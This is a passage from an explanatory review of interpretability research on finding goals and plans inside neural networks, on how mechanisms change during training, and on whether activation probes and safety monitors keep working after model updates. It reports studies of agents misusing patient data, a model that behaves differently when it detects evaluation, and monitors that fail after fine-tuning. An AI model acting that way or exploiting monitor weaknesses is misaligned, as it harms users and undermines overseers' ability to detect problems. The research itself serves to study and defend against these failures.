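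It is also unclear whether the edits changed the agent's goal. The 11 channels record where the cheese is, so an agent given a false position could still be seeking cheese, but in the wrong place. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese direction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. A change of goal would be clearer if the agent registered the cheese correctly but went looking for something else.

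The cheese's position can therefore be decoded from the network and affects the agent's behavior, but it doesn't determine whether the agent will go to the cheese. The best available rule for predicting that uses the three distances, which the researchers identified by watching the agent.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban well although it has no built-in planner or model of the game.

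The researchers fitted probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or that no box would leave it again. Other probes predicted the direction of the agent's next step onto the square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Plotted as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to plan.

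To test whether the routes affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way to finish. They added the probes' vectors to the activations so that the network would represent the long way as its plan. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size. The success rates were:

| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe vectors | Agent's own route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
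|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied widely between sets. This makes 56.2% weaker evidence than it would seem without the comparison. An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level. The agent then reached the same result by a worse route, so the researchers had changed its plan but not its goal.

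Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a way to read the plan in a similar network without probes. In some channels, a high activation on a square means that a box there will move in a certain direction, such as right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carried parts of the plan. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the rate at which the agent solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also did the same to 37 randomly chosen plan channels, and the rate still fell by 41.3%.

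Editing these channels also controlled the agent better than editing along the probes' directions. Edits to the agent's own movement succeeded 53.2% of the time with the channels and 20.7% with the probes' directions. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had put some weight on channels merely correlated with the plan.

The researchers also used the channels to work out how the network plans. It starts paths at the boxes and at the targets and extends them a few squares at a time until they meet. Obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, which is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism.

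They also claim to have found the first agent that is clearly a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and others introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a learned goal through its own internal reasoning. They treat the plan channels as something like a value function, since high activations mark moves worth making. But this value function doesn't match the reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, so a longer route should have a lower value, yet the activations don't reflect length at all.

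The agent still tends to take short routes, because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. If each end grows by two squares per round, a route of 8 squares is complete after two rounds and a route of 16 after four, by which time the shorter route may have suppressed the longer one. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Because the preference for short routes came from the timing of the computation, someone who searched the activations for a penalty per step would have found nothing, and might have concluded that the agent was indifferent to length.

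The goal of putting boxes on targets is hard to locate for a similar reason. The nearest thing to it is the set of connections that start paths at targets. These connections are part of the weights, so they are present on every board, whatever the current plan is.

### A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

Leela Chess Zero is a very strong chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and asked whether the network alone considers future moves. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one didn't.

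Their main technique was activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a network's activations from one input into its processing of another. They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied activations from the altered position one square at a time. The square where the third move would land, counting each player's turn as one move, was unusually important. In one layer, patching it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect of 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

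The researchers had chosen difficult puzzles that the network solved, so their result doesn't show how the network plays in general. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, but how much a future move's square mattered depended heavily on the type of puzzle. One component that mattered most in one type mattered less in others. Researchers who studied only that type would have overestimated how generally the network relied on that component.

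The predictive test was harder still. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the network's top choice at some intermediate layer was the correct move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but its final choice was a different move.

Look-ahead worked much as usual in these "forgotten" puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles the network solved, and patching the same squares had similar but smaller effects. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles that estimate was better after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Anyone predicting the network's move from its look-ahead or from this estimate would therefore have expected the correct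 move.

The correct moves were often sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet ones. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which works well in ordinary games. They steered the network to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, after which it solved 71.7% of a large set of forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000, it solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Their measures of safety came from a different chess program and may not match anything in this network, but the steering results make their explanation plausible.

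A goal could fail in the same way. A model might contain a decodable representation of what its developers want that influences its output, but a habit in later layers could still determine what the model does in unusual cases. An inspector would have to find both the intended goal and whatever competes with it.

### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Language models don't have a single reward that researchers can compare with what they find inside. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues instead asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The function assigns each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number.

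A utility function fits a model's preferences well only if they are consistent. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Three outcomes form three pairs, which a model can answer in eight ways. Two of the eight are circular, so a model that answered at random would contradict itself a quarter of the time. Larger models were more consistent, and linear probes could recover more of their fitted utilities from the activations. This suggests that preferences become easier to read with scale, which would help inspectors.

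But a model forced to choose gives an answer even when it has no preference, and it might answer differently if the question were worded differently. A model might also rank outcomes consistently because its training texts do. Such a ranking would still have to pass the causal test and predict what the model does when it has a task and the means to act.

### An axis for being on the right track

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) examines the more modest question of whether Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, keeps track of how likely its current approach is to succeed.

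They began with 300 conversations, written by Claude Opus 4.6, in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. If the rule is to include a dash, the player eventually works it out and writes, for example, "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The researchers averaged Qwen's activations over the words after the dash and subtracted the average over the words before it. They averaged these differences over all the conversations to get a direction, which they call the value axis. The shutdown probe (2, 0, 1) came from the same kind of subtraction.

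The researchers tested the axis on 25 rules that they had kept out of this calculation. It distinguished the words before success from those after it with a score above 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. But the words after success also come later in the paragraph, so a direction that only tracked position might do well on this test too. Other tasks provide stronger evidence. In difficult maths problems, activations along the axis were lower when the model was less confident in its answer, and they dropped just before it changed its approach. In 225 programming problems, activations tended to be higher for correct code than for corrupted versions, although the difference was smaller for subtle bugs than for scrambled lines.

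Steering had the expected effects. When the researchers pushed the activations towards high value, the model reconsidered its work less often and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. When they pushed towards low value, it changed course more often and filled its code with rambling explanations. Steering towards high value also made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether its solution was correct, and less likely when asked whether it was incorrect, so the steering wasn't simply making the word "yes" more probable.

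This is a good result on the decodable and causal tests, and a fair one on stability, since the axis came from a guessing game and worked on maths and code. But the axis measures confidence, not a goal. The researchers also trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word whenever it appeared in a list. They then had each copy produce every word on a list and checked which one scored highest on the axis. The preferred word scored highest in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. Training therefore had a detectable effect, but another word still scored highest in almost two thirds of trials.

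The trace also appeared only when the model itself produced the word, not when the word was in the user's message, and increasing an option's value there didn't make the model more likely to choose it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course more than how desirable the word is. As an odd consequence, models wrote fewer comments in their code when they had to use their preferred word in its variable names.

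Readings from ordinary conversations are also ambiguous. Among real users' questions, politically sensitive ones, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, had some of the lowest readings, and requests to extract a figure from a text and return it in a fixed format had some of the highest. The high readings don't show that the model likes extracting figures. The researchers also tested a larger model that others had trained to behave differently during evaluations. Readings were higher when the model's instructions indicated an evaluation, perhaps because the model associated evaluations with reward or because evaluations define success more clearly.

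Most of the experiments used one fairly small model. The researchers say that there are many reasonable ways to construct such an axis, and that theirs may include accidental features of the guessing game. They don't know whether larger models track value in the same way, or whether the mechanism comes from the original training on text or from later stages. The finding is less likely to be an accident because of a related result they report. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov reportedly used a different method in 2026, on models trained by reinforcement learning, and found a "functional welfare axis" that had similar effects on confidence and changes of course when models were steered along it.

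### One goal or many dispositions

All this work assumes that networks contain fairly definite goals. A sceptic could reply that a language model has thousands of dispositions, each triggered by certain contexts, and no goal stored in any one place. The maze network provides some evidence for this view. Although it was small and training rewarded it for a single thing, Mini and colleagues describe it as pursuing several goals depending on context, with representations that are redundant and spread out.

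The behaviour of larger systems fits this description too. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language-model agents in realistic situations that contained no harmful request. In one example, an agent that summarises hospital records can save time by uploading them to an outside service, which would expose patients' data. Misconduct was common across the models, and how often it occurred depended strongly on the persona the prompt gave the agent and on how real the prompt made the situation seem. The settings that control how randomly a model picks its words made little difference. These tests didn't examine the models' internals, but they make it hard to believe that one fixed goal, applied the same way everywhere, explains the agents' conduct.

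If the sceptic is right, inspectors can't read a goal at one checkpoint and compare it with the goal at the next, but they could still track what the system does in each kind of situation. Suppose a maze agent goes for the cheese in 90% of mazes where it is near and 30% where it is far, and after further training both figures are 60%. If near and far mazes are equally common, the overall rate is 60% at both checkpoints, but the separate rates show that the agent has stopped responding to distance. That would be a form of value drift, even though no single goal had replaced another.

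Inspectors could build much of this profile from behaviour alone, as Mini and colleagues did with their three distances. Examining the network's internals would mainly help them find which features of a situation switch one disposition on and another off, and so suggest situations to test. But a profile covers only the situations that someone thought to include, and a sharp left turn would bring ones that nobody had considered.

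The two views may also fit different stages of development. If preferences become more consistent with scale, a model that starts as a loose collection of dispositions could later acquire something closer to a single goal. Developers who assumed either view throughout would miss that change, so it would be worth tracking how consistent a model's choices are.

### From a current plan to a terminal value

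A terminal value is what a system pursues for its own sake. The most successful readings so far are of other things, such as an agent's planned route in Sokoban or a move that a network is considering in chess. The value axis gives an estimate of whether the current attempt is going well, but it doesn't show what the attempt is for. A model that was helping its user well would fit a high-confidence reading, but one that was deceiving the user well might fit it equally. Jiang and colleagues suggest testing whether models trained to be misaligned assign higher value to misaligned actions, but they haven't done this.

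An inspector who could read many of an agent's plans might try to infer its terminal value from what the plans had in common. Decoded plans provide more evidence than behaviour, because they can include routes that the agent considered and abandoned. But plans from training can't separate "get the coin" from "go right" any better than behaviour could. The inspector would have to move the coin and read the agent's new plan. That takes a small change to the level in a video game, but with a language model the inspector would first have to guess which two goals to separate.

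## How internal mechanisms change when a model acquires new abilities

Researchers who find a plan or goal in a model can use it to track value drift only if they can still recognise it after the model improves. Soares expects a jump in capabilities to change a system's thinking so much that earlier readings become useless. Researchers can test milder versions of this claim because language models acquire many abilities during training and some developers publish intermediate checkpoints.

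When a model gains an ability, one of four things can happen to a mechanism it already had:

| What happens to the mechanism | What becomes wrong in an inspector's old description |
|---|---|
| It persists | Nothing |
| Other components take over, but the algorithm stays the same | Where to look |
| Its components acquire a new use | What those components are for |
| It disappears | Everything |

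### How induction heads form

Researchers know most about induction heads, the attention heads that continue sequences from earlier in a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain that they depend on a pair of heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find earlier occurrences of the current token and makes the tokens that followed them more likely. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This also makes the model worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appears.

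Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 nats until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of every size. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't contain the pair of heads that induction requires, never went through the change.

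To check that this wasn't a coincidence, the researchers altered the architecture so that a single head could combine information about a token and the one before it. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning from the start of the change until the end of training, so the mechanism persisted in these models.

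The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each model and didn't remove any heads. Some broader change, such as learning to combine the outputs of different layers, might have produced both the induction heads and the improvement. They also warned that a constant score doesn't imply a constant mechanism. Models keep getting better at predicting the 50th token, so keeping the loss on later tokens 0.4 nats lower may require new mechanisms.

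An obvious change in behaviour can correspond to a small change inside the network. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer on a minimal task moves its weights in at most 19 independent directions. In their experiments, only three of these accounted for the induction head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length. The small number of directions is encouraging for anyone who worries that transitions will involve most of a network, although the researchers knew beforehand which mechanism they were looking for.

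### New heads, same algorithm

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed several circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each. In one task, John and Mary go to a shop, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". The researchers worked out how a finished model with 160 million parameters did this:

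1. Induction heads register that John's name has appeared before.
2. Other heads use this information to direct later heads away from John.
3. Some of the later heads copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output, while others make the repeated name less likely.

The heads that carried out these steps changed during training. One started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. In a different circuit, one head produced the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function near the end of training, just as another head became better at it. The model's performance stayed fairly steady throughout.

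The researchers then measured how much each step of the algorithm contributed at successive checkpoints. The contributions were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They didn't shift dramatically when heads changed. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same algorithm. The components of larger models' circuits also tended to change less, although the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" changed significantly even late in training.

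An inspector who had recorded only the position of the name-copying head would have lost track of the mechanism at 30 billion tokens, and would have needed a record of what the head did to search for its replacement. But Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm for only this one task, which even small models can do, and they expect that harder tasks with more possible solutions may behave differently. They also worked backwards from the finished model, whereas someone looking for value drift would have to start from a known mechanism and find a successor that nobody had yet described.

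### Induction heads with a new function

Models can often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two possible explanations, induction heads and function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads output a compact representation of the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding that representation to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any useful examples.

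In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and gradually became stronger until the end of training. Many function-vector heads had at first behaved as much like induction heads as the heads that remained induction heads, but this behaviour faded as the new one developed. No function-vector head became an induction head.

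By the end of training, function-vector heads mattered far more than induction heads for learning from examples, except in the smallest model, where the two kinds mattered about equally. Removing the function-vector heads greatly reduced the models' accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that weren't also strong function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing heads at random.

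This seems to contradict the earlier finding that induction heads drive in-context learning in large part because the two groups measured in-context learning differently. When Yin and Steinhardt compared loss on the 500th and 50th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had done, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters.

Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that the simpler induction mechanism is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, some heads may perform several functions at once, and look less like induction heads only because their attention becomes more varied. But removing function-vector heads that show little induction behaviour still harms performance a lot, which is hard to reconcile with this alternative. The stepping-stone explanation is incomplete too, because some function-vector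 heads never behaved much like induction heads. The researchers suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

On either account, a label that was correct for one of these heads at step 1,000 would have been wrong or incomplete by the end of training. The change was gradual, so developers who updated their labels only after a sharp transition could have missed it.

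### An ability that appears and then fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on images of handwritten characters, each with a label. A model was given eight labelled characters and then had to label another. It could find a matching character in the sequence and copy its label, or use a label learned in training. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers tested the models with new labels assigned at random in each sequence, so that only copying would work.

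The models learned to copy from the sequence, then lost the ability while their training loss was still falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed this decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. Most of these experiments ran for 50 million steps. The ability faded in models of various sizes and on several datasets, but a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent this.

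*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined a two-layer model to find out what had replaced its copying strategy. The model had memorized the label for each character, but it could use this memory only if the label also appeared somewhere in the sequence. Suppose training always pairs character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25. When the researchers swap the labels in a test sequence and ask about X, a model that copies from the sequence answers 25, and one that relies on its memory answers 24. Early in training the model mostly gave the copied label, and by the end it gave the memorized one.

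The induction heads in the second layer hardly changed during this switch, but the heads in the first layer stopped passing on information about the previous token and began passing on information about the current one. When the researchers put the final version of the second layer into earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints behaved almost the same as before, except at the very start of training. The induction heads had become part of the strategy that replaced copying. The new strategy had also helped the old one to emerge, because both needed the same second layer.

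Here the algorithm changed while the most recognisable heads stayed the same, unlike in the Pythia models, where the heads changed but the algorithm didn't. A monitor that checked only for induction heads would have missed the change. The training loss didn't reveal it either, since both strategies produce the right answers on the training data. As with the coin in CoinRun, the researchers needed a test on which the two strategies would produce different results.

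The models are small, the task is artificial, and the result depends on the data. The ability to copy persisted when the character in question was identical to one in the sequence, rather than another example of the same character.

### Following features through training

Features are closer than attention heads to the concepts an inspector would want to track, but they are harder to follow during training. Barez and colleagues explain that a network may represent the same concept in a different direction at each checkpoint, so a feature from one checkpoint can't automatically be paired with one from the next. Researchers have tried several ways of matching features across checkpoints.

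*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) takes the most direct approach, fitting a continuous series of sparse autoencoders to successive checkpoints. It reports that features form gradually, and that their directions keep moving after their meanings are established and settle only late in training. A concept can therefore survive while its location changes, much as the name-copying algorithm did. This movement can cause false alarms, because a comparison of two checkpoints may show a difference when the concept has only moved.

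Another option is to fit one dictionary to several checkpoints together. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) did this for Pythia checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and compared how much each feature contributed at each checkpoint. For a feature that detects the word ending "-ists", the shares were 45%, 41% and 14%. This suggests that the feature became less important as the model learned, which fits Barez and colleagues' description of features for word fragments and other surface details forming before more abstract ones. But the method is least accurate after large changes, when an inspector would most need it. Across larger gaps in training, more dictionary entries never became active, and the reconstructed activations raised the model's loss by more.

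*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies a related method to a later stage of training. It keeps one dictionary fixed and uses it to describe every checkpoint of a reinforcement-learning run. The drift of a feature f is the change in its average activation between the first checkpoint and the last:

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

A positive drift means that reinforcement learning amplified the feature, and a negative drift means that the feature was suppressed. But the average can hide a change. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of examples with a strength of 2, and later on 20% with a strength of 1. The average is 0.2 both times, so the drift is zero even though the feature now responds to twice as many examples. The researchers therefore also track how often each feature is active. A fixed dictionary still has no entry for a concept that the model acquires later.

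### Whether the changes are really sudden

A change may look sudden only because of how researchers measure it, as Perez and Nanda illustrated with their ten-step task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes a well-known version of this objection by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who replotted several apparent jumps using continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement as models got larger, but allowed that some jumps might be real. Kendiukhov adds that a model's loss on its training text predicts its abilities better than its size does. An ability that seems to appear at a certain size may therefore depend on how well a model has learned its training text.

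All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain why induction heads appear to form suddenly, because loss and attention are both continuous measures. But whether the change counts as sudden depends on the timescale. Induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is only 1% or 2% of a large model's training but doubles the amount of text the model has read. Function-vector heads develop over almost 90% of Pythia's training, but this is just over three doublings, compared with one for induction heads.

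The same question affects a more recent result. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured how the representation of a document changes from layer to layer, at 19 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Between steps 256 and 512, two measures jumped together:

- The proportion of later-layer representations in a region typical of trained models rose from almost none to the vast majority.
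- The extent to which each layer's change continued the previous layer's change fell to nearly zero.

A third measure tracked whether slightly different representations become more alike as they pass through the layers, and it changed without a jump. The researchers interpret the whole event as a phase transition.

Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, so the change could have been spread over all 256 steps. The two jumps may also not be independent evidence, because the researchers could reproduce the second by mixing the values typical of trained and untrained networks in the proportions given by the first. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the change happened between roughly 0.5 and 1.1 billion tokens. Induction heads form later in these models, at around 2 billion tokens, so the change seems to be a separate reorganization. Nobody has shown how it affects the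 meaning of any particular feature.

A real jump in an ability could also come from gradual changes in its parts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held some of a network's activations fixed throughout training and identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce the sudden change. Suppose three such circuits strengthen at the same steady rate, and the ability is proportional to the product of their strengths. The ability is at 12.5% of its final level when each circuit is at half its final strength, and at about 51% when each is at 80%, so almost half the ability arrives in the last fifth of the time. Researchers would still see this acceleration with a more sensitive test of the ability, but they would see steady growth if they measured the three circuits separately.

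A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden changes inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe a study of a million tokens in which a model's predictions for individual tokens suddenly improved or worsened, often at the same points in separate training runs. Most of these changes don't show up in the average loss.

### Whether different models learn similar representations

If models tended towards the same representations, as Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis implies, an interpretation of one would be more likely to apply to its successors. Barez and colleagues report that training runs that differ only in their random starting point form largely the same representations at similar times. Song and colleagues compared eight trained models from five families, built by four institutions, on two measures. The first is how distinct a document's average representation is from those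 of other documents, relative to the variation within the document. The second is the number of directions in which its tokens' representations vary.

All eight models ended up in the same small region. They typically differed from the group's average by a factor of about 1.2, while groups of untrained networks differed by factors of about 2 to 25. This is evidence of convergence, but in a very general sense, because neither of Song and colleagues' numbers changes if someone rotates the space of activations or exchanges two neurons. Exchanging the first two neurons in the three-neuron example would change the average for shutdown messages from (2.0, 0.5, 1.5) to (0.5, 2.0, 1.5), and its score on the probe (2, 0, 1) would drop from 5.5 to 2.5, below the threshold of 3. An inspector who knew about the exchange could correct the probe, but knowing only that the two networks had converged in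 this sense wouldn't be enough.

Evidence is mixed on whether small and large models use the same mechanisms. The circuit for completing the sentence about John and Mary was similar in small and large Pythia models, with minor differences in the kinds of heads involved. Yin and Steinhardt found a larger difference. Induction heads mattered for learning from examples in the smallest model but hardly at all in the large ones. They think this challenges strong claims that all models learn the same mechanisms.

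All these language models also learned from human writing, which may be partly why they converge. Under the conjecture that Hubinger credits to Olah, models can converge up to roughly human ability, and their concepts become alien only beyond it, so similarities among current models can't show whether the conjecture is right.

### How closely this resembles a later jump in capability

Most of these changes happened very early in training or in models with only a few layers, so they bear only a limited resemblance to a sharp left turn, which would happen to a large model that already had many abilities.

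A model may be harder to reorganize later in training. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers resumed training several times from the same checkpoint, with different random noise each time. Copies of an early checkpoint could reach quite different solutions, while copies of a later one usually reached solutions so similar that the loss hardly rose anywhere on a straight line between their weights. In other experiments, poor training data did permanent damage early in training but not later. Research that Kendiukhov reviews also suggests that models build on what they have already learned. When they learn new facts, they quickly form a rough circuit and then refine it, and they do so more efficiently if the facts relate to concepts they already know.

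This makes it less likely that ordinary further training would replace everything an inspector had identified. The old descriptions could still become incorrect, since induction heads also acquired new functions by building on existing mechanisms. None of these experiments gave a model a fundamentally new way of thinking.

They also don't cover capability gains that leave the weights unchanged, which Soares considers especially important. In-context learning is relevant because it lets a model pick up new behaviour from the text it is reading. Olsson and colleagues point out that this makes a model's behaviour after a long text harder to predict, and that a future model might use it for learning or optimization that developers never see in training. The formation of induction heads is therefore a small example of a model becoming able to learn outside training, but the researchers tracked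 how that ability formed, not what a model might later do with it.

The mechanisms in these studies also implement skills, and Soares expects skills to survive. Training helps preserve them. If a name-copying head stops working and nothing replaces it, the model makes more errors, and further training corrects them. Training would preserve a learned goal in this way only if losing the goal made the model perform worse in training. In the experiments with handwritten characters, copying from the sequence faded once another strategy did at least as well on the training data. A goal could fade in the same way if other goals led to performance at least as good in training.

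## Whether probes and feature dictionaries still work after further training

A probe or feature dictionary can stop working after further training even if the model keeps the goal or concept it detected. Training may have destroyed the information, or it may have changed only how the activations represent it. To tell which happened, researchers fit a new probe to the updated model. If the new probe works and the old one doesn't, the information has survived but its representation has changed.

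### When a concept's direction turns

Suppose a model's activations form two clouds, one for messages that announce a shutdown and one for all other messages. The centres of the clouds are 2 units apart, and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe scores a message by its position along one direction. If that direction runs from one centre to the other, the two groups' average scores differ by 2. If further training rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ and the probe keeps its old direction, the difference shrinks to 2 cos θ, while the standard deviation of the scores within each group stays at 1.

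Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Here

AUC = Φ(2 cos θ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. The √2 is there because each comparison involves the noise of two messages.

| Turn | Difference in average score | AUC of the old probe | AUC of a refitted probe |
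|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The old probe's score fell by only 0.03 over the first 30 degrees of rotation, but by 0.26 over the last 30. If the rotation were slow and steady, someone monitoring the score would see little wrong for a long time.

In practice, a probe's direction can turn fairly far during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes that detect whether a model recognises a test, fitted at several stages of training. In the open Olmo models, the probe's direction turned between the base version, which only predicts text, and the later versions that act as assistants, by about 44 degrees in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34 degrees in the 32-billion one. Turns of that size would lower the AUC in the example from 0.92 to about 0.85 and 0.88, respectively.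 Among the later versions, the direction turned by less than 4 degrees.

The angle between probes is only a rough guide, though, because real noise isn't equal in all directions and a network may store the same information more than once. In the picture-making system, the smile and "HAPPY" neurons always matched in the old pictures, so the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each classify all those pictures correctly even though they are at right angles. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes work in which Tsatsos applied probes from base models to their successors and found that this angle didn't reliably predict which probes would carry over.

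### Which monitors aged

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two open models and left the probes unchanged while the models went through twelve kinds of update. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Using several layers and training samples for each monitor gave 2,520 cases. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

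Some of the updates were quantizations, which store a model's weights less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. These caused a big drop in 1.9% of 840 cases and no failures. Duan's fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and caused big drops in 43% of cases, or 54% when the model had been quantized beforehand. About 14% of fine-tuned cases failed outright. The difference makes sense, because quantization is meant to preserve what a network computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it.

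The monitors also aged very differently. In a separate experiment, Duan tried to repair 216 monitors, 54 of each kind, without new labels:

| What the monitor detects | Median AUC before updates | Big drops across all updates | Needed repair | Repaired without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 51 of 54 | 51 |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 27 of 54 | 27 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 24 of 54 | 24 |
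| Unsafe requests, as opposed to safe lookalikes | 0.99 | 8% | 9 of 54 | 9 |

In total, 105 monitors needed no repair, and the method repaired all 111 that did.

Duan suggests that the presence of personal information is a narrow property, close to the surface of the text, and that fine-tuning displaces it more easily than a broad concept such as harm. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models to treat personal information differently. By contrast, the monitor for unsafe requests still worked well after training aimed at refusals, so developers can retrain a behaviour without making the related monitor useless.

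Part of the difference may be that some monitors separated their cases more widely to begin with. Such a monitor can lose much of that separation and still rank most cases correctly. In the two-cloud example, a turn of 45 degrees would lower an AUC of 0.993 to 0.958, which doesn't count as a big drop, but it would lower an AUC of 0.848 to 0.766, which does.

In most cases where a monitor had aged, the information was still in the model. Duan refitted probes in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan could also predict which monitors would age, using only facts available before the update. The predictions clearly beat simple averages for a kind of update absent from the predictor's training data, but only slightly for a model absent from it. This isn't surprising with only two models to learn from, but developers would worry most about new models.

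### Probes that lasted longer

Other studies found that probes degraded less. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether probes for a text's authorship still worked after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. At positions within the text, the old probes lost at most 0.15 units of separation on average, which would lower the AUC in the two-cloud example only from 0.92 to 0.90. But at the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes fitted to the trained model did worse than probes fitted to the base model had done, on at least one set of texts in four of the six model families.

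Duan's probes all read the last position of the prompt, which may partly explain why they degraded so much. When Duan tried probes on the models' responses, the AUC fell by 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the prompts. An inspector interested in goals would probably have to read from the responses, because that is where a model selects its actions.

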